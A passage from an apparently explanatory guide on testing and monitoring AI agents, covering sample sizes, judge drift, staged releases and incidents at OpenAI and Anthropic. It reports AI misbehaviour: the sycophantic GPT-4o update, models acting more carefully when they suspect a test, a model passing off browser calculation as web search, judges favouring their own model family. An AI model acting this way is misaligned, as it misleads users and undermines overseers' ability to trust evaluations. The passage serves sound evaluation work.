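Suppose that on 10% of the tasks only the old version passes, and on 5% only the new one does. Then d is 0.15, Δ is 0.05, and the shop needs about 460 tasks instead of two sets of 1,090. If the two versions' results were unrelated, d would be 0.35 and the formula would give 1,090 again.

This saving is smaller for an inconsistent agent, because its results differ between runs even when nobody has changed it. In the five repeated runs of AgentLens described earlier, half of the 32 combinations of scenario and user had mixed results. Based on the published counts, any two of those runs gave different verdicts on about 26% of the combinations. If d is 0.26, detecting a five-point fall takes about 800 tasks.

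Repeating each task helps more when the shop is comparing two versions than when it is estimating a success rate, because each task's difficulty cancels out of the comparison. If the change affects all tasks about equally, five runs of each version on 160 tasks are as good as one run of each on 800. Both options take 1,600 runs, but the first leaves the shop with 640 fewer tasks to write. If the change breaks a few kinds of request and doesn't affect the rest, a wider range of tasks is better.

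### Not worse by more than a stated margin

Suppose the shop tests both versions on 100 tasks. The current version passes 80 and the new one 76, with nine tasks that only the current version passes and five that only the new one passes. This test is too small to show whether the new version is as good as the current one, because the 95% interval for the change runs from about 11 points worse to 3 points better. A team in a hurry may mistake the lack of a statistically significant difference for evidence that the new version is as good.

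If a rule allows a release whenever a test finds no significant difference, a smaller test makes it easier for a worse version to pass. With 50 tasks per version, the shop would have about a nine in ten chance of releasing the version that has dropped to 75%.

A *non-inferiority test* requires evidence that the new version is not unacceptably worse than the old one. The shop first states the largest loss it would accept, such as 5 points, and releases the new version only if the whole interval lies above −5. The version in the example fails because its interval reaches down to −11. A version with an interval from −2 to −0.5 would pass even though it is significantly worse. Its interval excludes zero, so the loss is almost certainly real, but it is well within the 5-point margin.

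If the two versions are equally good and differ on 14% of tasks, the shop needs about 440 tasks for an 80% chance of passing this test. With a margin of 2.5 points instead of five, it needs about 1,760. The shop can't choose the margin by statistics alone. If it gets 10,000 refund requests a month, a five-point drop would give 500 more customers a month the wrong result, and the shop has to decide whether lower costs or better explanations are worth that.

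Losses within the margin can also add up. If each of four successive versions is 4 points worse than the one before it, all four could pass and leave the agent 16 points worse overall. To prevent this, the shop can also compare every candidate with one fixed older version.

### AgentLens in a company's nightly tests

AgentLens, a benchmark that Podivilov and colleagues published in July 2026, shows how one company has combined many of these steps. Most of the benchmark's developers work at Explyt, which makes a coding assistant, and they use it to compare versions of their product. The published version has 16 scenarios, all about Java programming.

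Some scenarios come from interviews in which programmers described work they had done that day or the day before. Others come from summaries of real conversations, used with the users' consent. The team grouped the summaries by features such as programming language and kind of task, looked for large groups that the benchmark didn't cover yet, and built a scenario for each using a suitable open-source project.

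Each scenario has two simulated users. The neutral one steps in only when the agent has clearly failed, while the irritable one may tease the agent but never misleads it. Programs then check the result, for example by running the project's tests, looking for compilation errors, or confirming that the agent changed only the files it was allowed to. A run passes only if it passes every check.

A model judge, GPT-5.4, also scores each transcript on five dimensions:

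- whether the end result is complete and fit for use
- whether the agent followed the user's explicit instructions
- whether it avoided pitfalls, such as going in circles or finishing too early
- how pleasant it was to work with
- how well it used its tools.

For each score, the judge writes a review that cites evidence from the transcript. The overall quality index is the plain average of six numbers: the five judged scores and the share of runs that pass the programmatic checks.

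The judge's scores therefore make up five sixths of the index. A new version could lose 12 points on the checks and make up for it by gaining 2.4 points on each judged dimension. The leaderboard shows how much two agents with the same index can differ.

| Agent | Index | Passed checks | End result | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explyt with Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 81.2% | 94 | 83 |
| Explyt with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 81.2% | 66 | 83 |
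| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.1 | 90.6% | 80 | 58 |
| Explyt with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.8 | 87.5% | 73 | 62 |

Explyt's assistant and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are practically tied when both use Sonnet 4.6. But Claude Code passed more checks and got better end results, while Explyt's assistant used its tools much better. Four agents on the full leaderboard passed more checks than the top-ranked agent.

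Podivilov and colleagues looked at whether the six parts measure different things. Across 15 systems, the judged scores correlate strongly with one another, from 0.68 to 0.96, with the highest correlation between pitfalls and pleasantness. Their correlations with the programmatic checks are weaker, from 0.40 to 0.69. The judged scores may correlate strongly because good agents do well on all of them, or because one judge's general impression of a transcript affects all five of its scores.

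To remove the effect of overall quality, Podivilov and colleagues divided each score by the system's index. Most of the strong correlations disappeared, and some became clearly negative, such as −0.74 between passing the checks and pleasantness. They conclude that the parts are largely not redundant. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because after the division each system's six scores must add up to the same total, so a higher score on one part means a lower total for the rest. If all six varied equally, their average correlation would be −0.2 even if they contained no separate information. The division therefore can't show whether the judge's five scores measure five different things.

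The index had a standard deviation of 0.94 points over the five repeated runs. Two runs of an unchanged agent will therefore usually differ by less than about 2.6 points, although five runs give only a rough estimate. The service hosting the model affected the score more. GLM-5.1 averaged 67.3 when Explyt ran it on its own machines and scored 60.6 through an outside provider. A team that changes providers should test the agent again as if it were a new version.

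Explyt runs the benchmark on a schedule, including nightly. The pipeline compares the current version with an earlier reference run and notifies the maintainers if it finds a significant decline. In these comparisons, the judge gets both transcripts and its earlier reviews of them, then decides, one dimension at a time, which agent did better. When Podivilov and colleagues swapped the order of the two agents, the average results hardly changed.

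The choice of judge mattered more than the order. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same 157 comparisons between agents based on those two models. They picked different winners in 23% of the comparisons. In 18%, each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5%, each preferred the agent from the other's. Pleasantness accounted for the largest share of the self-preference.

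One weekly run caught a fault that had left little trace in the agent's final answers. Two simultaneous tool calls had interfered with each other and crashed the agent, and the judge identified the exact error in its review. But the judge also favored the agent that crashed on four of the five themes it discussed, so a team that only checked which version had won would have missed the crash. The comparison had a p-value of 0.089, above the usual 5% level. If 0.089 were the threshold, an unchanged agent would trigger a false alarm about one time in 11 on each dimension. That rate is acceptable for an alert that only prompts an engineer to investigate, but too high for a rule that blocks releases.

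No published study compares the judge's scores with human ratings. Podivilov and colleagues say that in small internal trials, the judge agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but they don't consider this conclusive and leave a formal study for later. They also acknowledge that tasks written around their own assistant may favor it over competitors. This matters less when they compare two versions of that assistant, which is the main use they describe.

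### When the evidence conflicts

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. ChatGPT is mainly a chat product, but OpenAI's process for approving updates resembles the pipeline above. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

The update did well on most of OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who test each new model said its behavior "felt" slightly off, mostly in tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users had responded well.

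The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and was sure by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

An A/B test with ten times as many users would only have shown more precisely that people liked the update, when its fault was being too eager to please. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used those ratings as one of its measures. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not it has become more useful. The shop would make the same mistake if it rewrote its agent's instructions until customers gave higher ratings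 and then cited those ratings as proof that the new version was better, because the agent might have earned them by granting forbidden refunds.

The testers had only a vague impression of a problem, though, and a company that stopped every release on that basis would release very little. A better response is to turn the impression into a test. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so its good results didn't show whether the model was sycophantic. If the shop's testers find a new version too eager to please, the shop can write 30 tasks in which a customer insists on something the policy forbids, and run both the old and new versions on them before deciding.

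OpenAI said it would now treat problems with behavior, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is a rough measurement or testers' judgment. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also observed that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so the shop should test the exact candidate it plans to release, even if it has already tested each change separately.

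### When the model suspects a test

A good result before release is evidence about later behavior only if the agent behaves the same way in both settings. An agent that suspects it is being tested may be more careful than usual. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that this awareness has already influenced the results of tests for harmful or deceptive behavior.

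Suppose an agent skips the identity check in 10% of real conversations, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 95% of the shop's test runs, it will skip the check in only 0.5% of them and have about a 61% chance of a clean record over 100 runs. If it never suspected a test, that chance would be about 1 in 38,000. A clean record would therefore be good evidence only in the second case.

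Test awareness affects some results more than others. An agent can't pass a hard task just by realizing that it's in a test, so a high score still shows that it can do the work. But the score may not show whether the agent will take the same care when nobody seems to be checking.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The effect of such suspicion on a model's behavior is harder to establish. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own report on the model found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

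One remedy is to build the test from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the model's last reply from each, and has the candidate write a new one. Graders then look for bad behavior in the new replies to estimate how common it will be after release.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how recognizable these simulated conversations are. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, including SWE-bench, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Many of these were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or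 a request to save the answer as `solution.py`.

A model that can recognize a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works. In the same study, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, but in none of the runs on coding and mathematics benchmarks. An agent may behave differently because its test tasks look artificial, but the team testing it can't assume that it does.

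Forecasts from simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of bad behavior changed by at least half after a release. OpenAI's benchmark of difficult prompts got 7 of the 13 right. But when Williams and colleagues used simulated conversations to forecast the actual rates of 20 kinds of bad behavior for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

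The largest error was for a fault in which the model used its browser as a calculator but presented this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and real use. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies with a different software setup from the one that serves users, a mismatch they have since fixed. The method also can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, so it doesn't replace deliberate attempts to provoke rare and serious failures.

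Tools are the main difficulty in testing agents before release, because a candidate that hasn't passed its tests shouldn't be able to change live systems. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' replies. This model could consult the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of past tool results and read-only versions of other services. They showed a third model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The third model chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these aids.

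The shop could replay last month's refund conversations against a copy of its payment system. It would have to replace names and card numbers consistently, or the replacements would make the identity check fail. It should also start some replays at the customer's first message, because a replay that starts after the old agent verified the customer can't show whether the candidate would have done so. The customer's later messages were replies to the old agent, so testing the candidate on a complete refund conversation still requires a simulated customer.

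## How is quality checked once people use the agent?

After release, the shop no longer has a known right answer for each request, and it can't restore its payment system to an earlier state and rerun a conversation, as a test harness would. The requests also change from month to month, and the tools, the agent's model and the judge that grades the transcripts may change too.

A NIST report by Rao and colleagues, based on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers, found that methods for dealing with this are still immature. The report divides monitoring into six kinds: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Checking whether the agent still issues the right refunds is functionality monitoring. The obstacles listed for it include correct labels that arrive late or never, gradual changes that are hard to detect, and unclear thresholds for acting on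 a decline.

### Four kinds of drift

*Drift* is a change over time in the users' requests, the tools, the agent or the judge that alters what a score means.

An agent's score can change just because the mix of requests changes. Suppose the agent handles 90% of ordinary refunds correctly but only 50% of refunds for gifts. If a fifth of requests concern gifts, it succeeds 82% of the time. If that share rises to half in January, it succeeds 70% of the time, although it's no worse at either kind. The shop can detect this by scoring each kind of request separately.

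Tools and rules change, for example when the payment system starts reporting amounts in cents or the shop shortens its refund window to 14 days. The agent changes when an engineer edits its instructions or the company hosting its model alters the service. The judge can change in the same ways, since it is usually also a model hosted by another company.

If the judge's average grade for live runs falls, the shop can look for the cause by rerunning its fixed, code-graded benchmark on the agent customers are using. It can also have the current judge regrade a frozen set of old transcripts.

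| What changed | Fixed benchmark | Frozen transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Score changes | Grades stay the same |
| The judge | Score stays the same | Grades change |
| Customers' requests | Score stays the same | Grades stay the same |
| The live tools or policy | Score stays the same if the benchmark uses its own copies | Grades stay the same |

The table is valid only if the benchmark covers whatever changed. If the agent gets worse only at gift refunds and the benchmark doesn't test them, the result looks like a change in customers' requests. The benchmark also has to run through the live service, or it will miss faults in the servers.

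Benchmarks need new tasks as people find new uses for an agent. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and in those sessions people asked for planning, reviews and explanations as well as fixes, and switched between them. Most coding benchmarks contain only fixes. The shop can add new kinds of request as a separate group and keep the old tasks unchanged, so it can still compare this month's score with last year's.

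### Regrading the frozen transcripts

People should grade the frozen transcripts once, so that the shop can tell whether a changed judge has become more or less accurate. Some verdicts will differ each time the transcripts are regraded, even if the judge hasn't changed. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of a judge's verdicts on individual prompts changed on a rerun with nothing else different. That judge was comparing two closely matched models, so the rate should be lower where the right verdict is clearer. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If 20 of 200 verdicts change, ten in each direction, the cause is probably noise. If 18 go from pass to fail and two from fail to pass, the judge has almost certainly become stricter.

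A shop that tests for a change every day will get false alarms. With a 5% false alarm rate per test and independent tests, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, addresses this with a test that works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, and after each regraded item it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (g₀ − g)

Here g is the gap between the judge's grade and the human grade, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and g₀ is the average gap when monitoring began. The size of the bet, λ, is set before the new grade arrives. The stake grows if the judge becomes harsher, and a second series of bets covers the case where it becomes more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that a stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks it.

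Li tried this on chat answers and summaries, regrading one item from a frozen set of 200 for every five new items. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the test detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on chat answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With a frozen set of 50 and one regrading for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each. A conventional test repeated after every regrading raised a false alarm in 75% of the chat runs where nothing had changed.

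Li also told one judge to grade more strictly, which made the monitored product appear to get worse. The monitor attributed the drop to the judge if scores on the frozen set triggered an alarm before the live scores did or within 300 items afterwards. This rule was correct in 110 of 120 runs on chat answers and all 120 on summaries. In another experiment with the smaller frozen set and a much shorter wait, the monitor attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed. A team that regrades too little could therefore withdraw a good agent.

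### Replacing the judge

Sometimes the shop knows the judge is about to change because its provider is retiring the old version. The new version may be stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes on essay grading. All five altered the judge's severity, and the direction varied even within one company's models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive sizes of one judge and successive releases of another. Only the step between the two smallest sizes reliably improved accuracy.

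In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges grade the same research proposals. Qwen's new version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral's new version was also more lenient on average, but 93% of its scores were identical. It still wrote a specific reason for each proposal, so anyone who read only its comments might have thought it was working normally. The same version could still tell good from bad in code review, so the shop has to test a new judge on its own transcripts.

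Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls before a switch, to answer three questions in order:

1. Does the new judge still give different scores to good and bad work? If not, don't use it.
2. Has the order of the scores changed by more than repeated grading would explain? If so, regrade the old work with the new judge.
3. Has the whole scale moved up or down? If so, adjust for the difference.

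### Checking the refund agent's live runs

The shop's monitoring starts with a log that records each run's messages, tool calls and tool results, along with the versions of the model, scaffold, policy and judge. The log also needs an identifier that links the conversation to the payment record, because without it no program can compare what the agent promised with what the shop paid. Rao and colleagues list logs scattered across separate systems as a common obstacle.

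Programs then check every run. They confirm that the agent verified the customer before issuing a refund, that each refund it announced is in the payment records, and that the amount, card and delivery date meet the policy. A refund may take a few hours to appear in the records, so the check should wait before reporting a failure.

The judge reads a random sample of all transcripts and a second group of suspicious cases, such as runs that failed a check, runs where the customer complained or wrote again within a week, and unusually long conversations. People label part of each group, including some runs that the judge passed. They use the labels from the random sample to correct the judge's score, as described earlier.

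When people confirm a failure, an engineer turns it into a regression task with the same order, policy and date. Engineers run the task after a fix to check whether the problem returns.

Coding companies build benchmarks from live use in a similar way. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes a benchmark drawn from sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Cursor uses it together with measurements from live use. *REAP* (2026) automates the process but uses only conversations with a single user message, which at the shop would exclude every conversation in which the customer had to answer a security question.

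### Why suspicious cases can't give a failure rate

Suppose 100 of the month's 10,000 runs are bad, a true failure rate of 1%. The shop's rules flag 400 suspicious runs, and people find that 60 of them are bad. The failure rate among flagged runs is 15%, which is a poor estimate of the agent's overall rate because the rules selected runs that looked bad. Dividing the 60 failures by all 10,000 runs gives 0.6%, which is too low because it counts the other 9,600 runs as good.

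The shop has to sample those runs too. If people read 1,200 of them at random and find five bad ones, the estimate for all runs is

(400 / 10,000) × 15% + (9,600 / 10,000) × (5 / 1,200) = 1.0%

with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 1.5%.

The failure rate among suspicious transcripts isn't a reliable way to track the agent's quality over time either, because it depends on which transcripts are flagged. If an engineer adds a rule that flags any customer who writes in capital letters, the rate will probably fall even though the agent hasn't changed. Reviewing suspicious transcripts is still the way to find failures to fix with the least effort. In this example, people find one failure in every seven suspicious transcripts, compared with one in every 240 of the others.

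### When failures are rare

A judge that works well before release can produce mostly false alarms afterwards. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 0.90, so it flags 90% of bad runs, and a specificity of 0.95, so it wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If the shop has it read all 10,000 runs, of which 1% are bad, it will flag about 90 bad runs and 495 good ones.

| | Bad runs | Good runs | Share of flags that are right |
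|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 9,900 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Also flagged by a second, independent check | 81 | 25 | 77% |

About six of every seven flags from the model judge are false because only 1% of runs are bad. On a test suite where 20% of runs fail, about 18% of the same judge's flags would be false.

The second check in the table has the same error rates as the judge and covers only the runs the judge flagged. It reduces the reviewers' work from 585 transcripts to 106 but raises the number of bad runs that nobody reviews from 10 to 19. If the shop instead reviewed every run that either check flagged, it would catch 99 of the 100 bad runs but have to read about 1,060 transcripts.

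The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the second check repeated half of the judge's false alarms, only about 25% of the remaining flags would be right. A lookup in the payment system, where it applies, is therefore a better second check than another model reading the same transcript.

Small changes in the judge also matter more when failures are rare. If the agent's failure rate doubled to 2%, flags would rise from 585 to 670. If the agent stayed the same but the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.95 to 0.94, flags would rise to 684. Unless the shop measured the judge again, the correction formula would use the old calibration and turn those 684 flags into an estimated failure rate of about 2.2%, more than twice the true rate.

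### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed weeks of user complaints about the company's coding agent to three separate changes that had made the agent worse. None of the changes affected the model that other companies use through Anthropic's API.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal evaluations showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks at medium effort, and Anthropic decided that the exchange was worth it. But evaluations can't determine how much users will mind a loss of quality, and users disagreed with the decision. Anthropic first tried making the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default,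 and on April 7 it restored the higher one.

The second change, on March 26, was meant to save money and time when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn as well. The agent therefore kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

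This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and benchmark runs rarely pause that long. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10. It later had its automated reviewer check the faulty code with access to the related repositories. The reviewer found the bug when using Claude Opus 4.7 but not when using Opus 4.6. Anthropic is now giving the reviewer access to more repositories.

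On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the agent to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in its final response. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

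A drop that small is easy to miss. If the drop is three percentage points, and two runs of an unchanged agent disagree on 26% of tasks, as they did in AgentLens, then by the formula given earlier a test needs about 2,260 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The three faults began on different dates and affected different users, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation, and its evaluations didn't reproduce them at first. It credits users who sent specific examples with allowing it to find the causes. It now plans to

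- have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get
- run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the agent's instructions
- keep testing the effect of individual lines
- introduce any change that might reduce intelligence gradually, with a waiting period and more tests.

### The serving faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar problem in August and September 2025, but the causes were in the servers that run its models.

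On August 5, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic then made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

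A second fault, introduced on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third appeared when new code for choosing the next token exposed an old bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token. Anthropic corrected or withdrew the faulty changes in September, although the routing fix took longer to reach some partners' platforms.

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks and released them to small groups first, but it says its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An average score would also have hidden the first fault, because a benchmark of single questions sent through the live service would have lost only 0.8 points even if every misrouted request had failed. Anthropic's privacy rules further slowed the search by limiting which conversations engineers could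 read.

Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, tests for unexpected characters, and a plan to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Continuous testing would suit detecting server faults like these, but it would probably have missed the 2026 reasoning bug unless some test sessions had sat idle for an hour. In both years, users' complaints prompted the investigation. The complaints were confusing at first, but specific examples helped Anthropic find the causes.

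The shop can reduce the risk of hidden faults by comparing groups of runs, for example by server, software version, type of request and length of conversation. Li found that when quality fell mildly on only one topic, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop, while one that pooled all topics never did.

### Releasing a version in stages

Before releasing a new version to anyone, a team can use *shadow deployment*, in which the candidate receives copies of live requests but users never see its answers. This has the same limits as replaying conversations, since the candidate can't issue refunds and the customer is replying to the old version.

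A *staged release* gives the new version to a small share of customers, then to more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage, but a small stage can miss a rare fault. If the new version skips the identity check in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that a stage of 100 runs will include no skipped checks. The shop should decide how many runs each stage needs, as well as how many days it lasts.

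An A/B test runs both versions during the same period on randomly chosen customers, so both versions get the same mix of requests, the same tools and the same judge. Drift in any of these affects both about equally. The shop can also compare what customers do, such as how often they write again or dispute a payment.

*REAP* warns that A/B tests can take weeks and may give some users a worse product in the meantime. Suppose 2% of customers complain about the old version and 3% about the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the shop needs about 3,800 customers for each version, which would take more than three weeks.

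Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) describe 24 such tests in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. Their model suggests edits as a programmer types, so it's simpler than an agent. They stopped four tests early, mostly because interim results showed clear harm. They also found that changing the software around a model can matter a great deal. Hiding suggestions that users had already ignored, without changing the model, cut dismissed suggestions per user by 22.4%.

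A long series of tests will produce some good results by chance. In the final test, dismissed suggestions fell by 10.1%, which was significant at the 5% level but not after correcting for the 12 measures in the experiment. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a winner by its A/B result tends to exaggerate its measured benefit.

### What users' ratings add

Users can report problems that nobody thought to test for, but few of them do. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked people to rate the coding agent OpenHands from one to five stars after each piece of work. They collected over 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users, who rated only about 5% of the sessions.

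In the OpenHands data, the average rating was 4.07, and people who left ratings had sent more messages than those who didn't. A participant in NIST's workshops, however, expected pop-up surveys to attract mainly unhappy people. The shop therefore can't assume its ratings are too low or too high, and should have people label some conversations from customers who left no rating.

Model judges predicted the ratings poorly. Predictions from the three that Chen and colleagues tried had correlations of 0.14 to 0.23 with the real ratings, while a conventional statistical model reached 0.29 using features such as the user's mood and whether the agent had submitted code. The judges may still be good at recognizing correct work, since a user may be satisfied with code that later fails.

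Chen and colleagues filled in missing ratings with the predicted ones, using a form of prediction-powered inference, and report intervals about 40% narrower on average. But with a correlation of 0.29, the method should narrow an interval by only about 4%. One possible explanation is that they trained the prediction model on some of the ratings they analyzed, which would make the intervals look too precise.

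Ratings can also reward the wrong behavior, as they did when OpenAI released its overly flattering GPT-4o update.

### Do offline scores predict results with users?

Studies comparing pre-release tests with results from real users have mixed findings. Chen and colleagues compared user ratings with results on seven benchmarks, each matched to a similar kind of work. When Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, larger benchmark gains tended to accompany larger rating gains (correlation 0.66). GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users rated it 7.8% lower overall and preferred Claude on four of the seven kinds of work.

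The paper reports the correlation for the second comparison as −0.11 in the text and −0.18 in the results table, but calculating it from the table's seven pairs of figures gives about +0.30. With only seven points, some based on as few as 35 ratings, none of these values shows a relationship either way. The disagreement about which model was better is stronger evidence that a team can't rely on benchmarks alone.

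At GitHub Copilot, Gong and colleagues compared five offline benchmarks with their 20 completed A/B tests and found no statistically significant relationships after correcting for the number of comparisons. One benchmark used hybrid grading, which compared each suggestion with examples that people had scored and used a model judge when none matched. Candidates' scores on it correlated weakly with the number of accepted suggestions (rank correlations of 0.25 in the project's first phase and 0.05 in its second) and more strongly with the number dismissed (0.84 and 0.60). The benchmark may have rewarded models for making more suggestions, whether or not users wanted them.

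These results probably understate the value of offline tests. Gong and colleagues chose candidates for A/B tests partly by their offline results, so the worst ones never reached users and don't appear in the correlations. They also kept 19 cases to check for known faults, such as misplaced code, that can go unnoticed in average A/B results.

How well an offline score predicts live performance also depends on what the score measures. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranked code review tools on a fixed set of 50 expert-annotated code changes, and again on over 500,000 live changes based on how developers responded to the tools' comments. The rankings by precision, the share of a tool's comments that were worthwhile, agreed fairly well (correlation 0.69). The rankings by F1 score, which also counts the problems a tool missed, didn't agree at all (−0.05). A tool can do well offline and badly live if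 it finds real problems that developers don't bother to fix.

Judges' scores did better in *A/B Agent* (2026), where they correlated at 0.67 with the results of live A/B tests, but that judge graded proposed product changes rather than an agent's runs. The simulated conversations that Williams and colleagues tested also usually predicted whether a fault would become more or less common. In eight of the 11 cases where a fault's rate changed by a factor of more than 1.5, the forecast was closer to the new rate than the previous model's rate was.

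The shop can measure the relationship for itself by recording the benchmark score, the judge's score and the live result for every version it releases. With one release a month, it will have only 12 data points after a year, so it should treat any correlation as a rough guide.

### Privacy and cost

Refund conversations contain names, addresses and order histories. The shop can replace card numbers with consistent codes before it sends transcripts to a judge, limit who may read them, and delete them after a set time.

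Privacy rules also limit which conversations a company can study. For its simulated deployments, OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed, all from people who allow their data to be used to improve its models. The results may not hold for people who refuse. Outside researchers usually can't see such conversations, as OpenAI points out, so they can't easily check a company's figures.

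The judge itself may be cheap. Li's stronger judge cost about $0.0016 for a call with 600 tokens of input, or $16 for 10,000 calls. If a refund transcript is ten times as long, judging every run would cost roughly $160 a month. Li also ran a cheaper judge on every item and regraded 30% of them with the stronger one, which in total cost about 64% as much as using the stronger judge throughout.

Human review is likely to be the larger expense. Reading the 400 suspicious transcripts and the random sample of 1,200 would take 80 hours a month at three minutes each. The shop could cut the random sample to 300 and still notice a serious decline, but it would expect to find only one or two bad runs, too few to tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% one.
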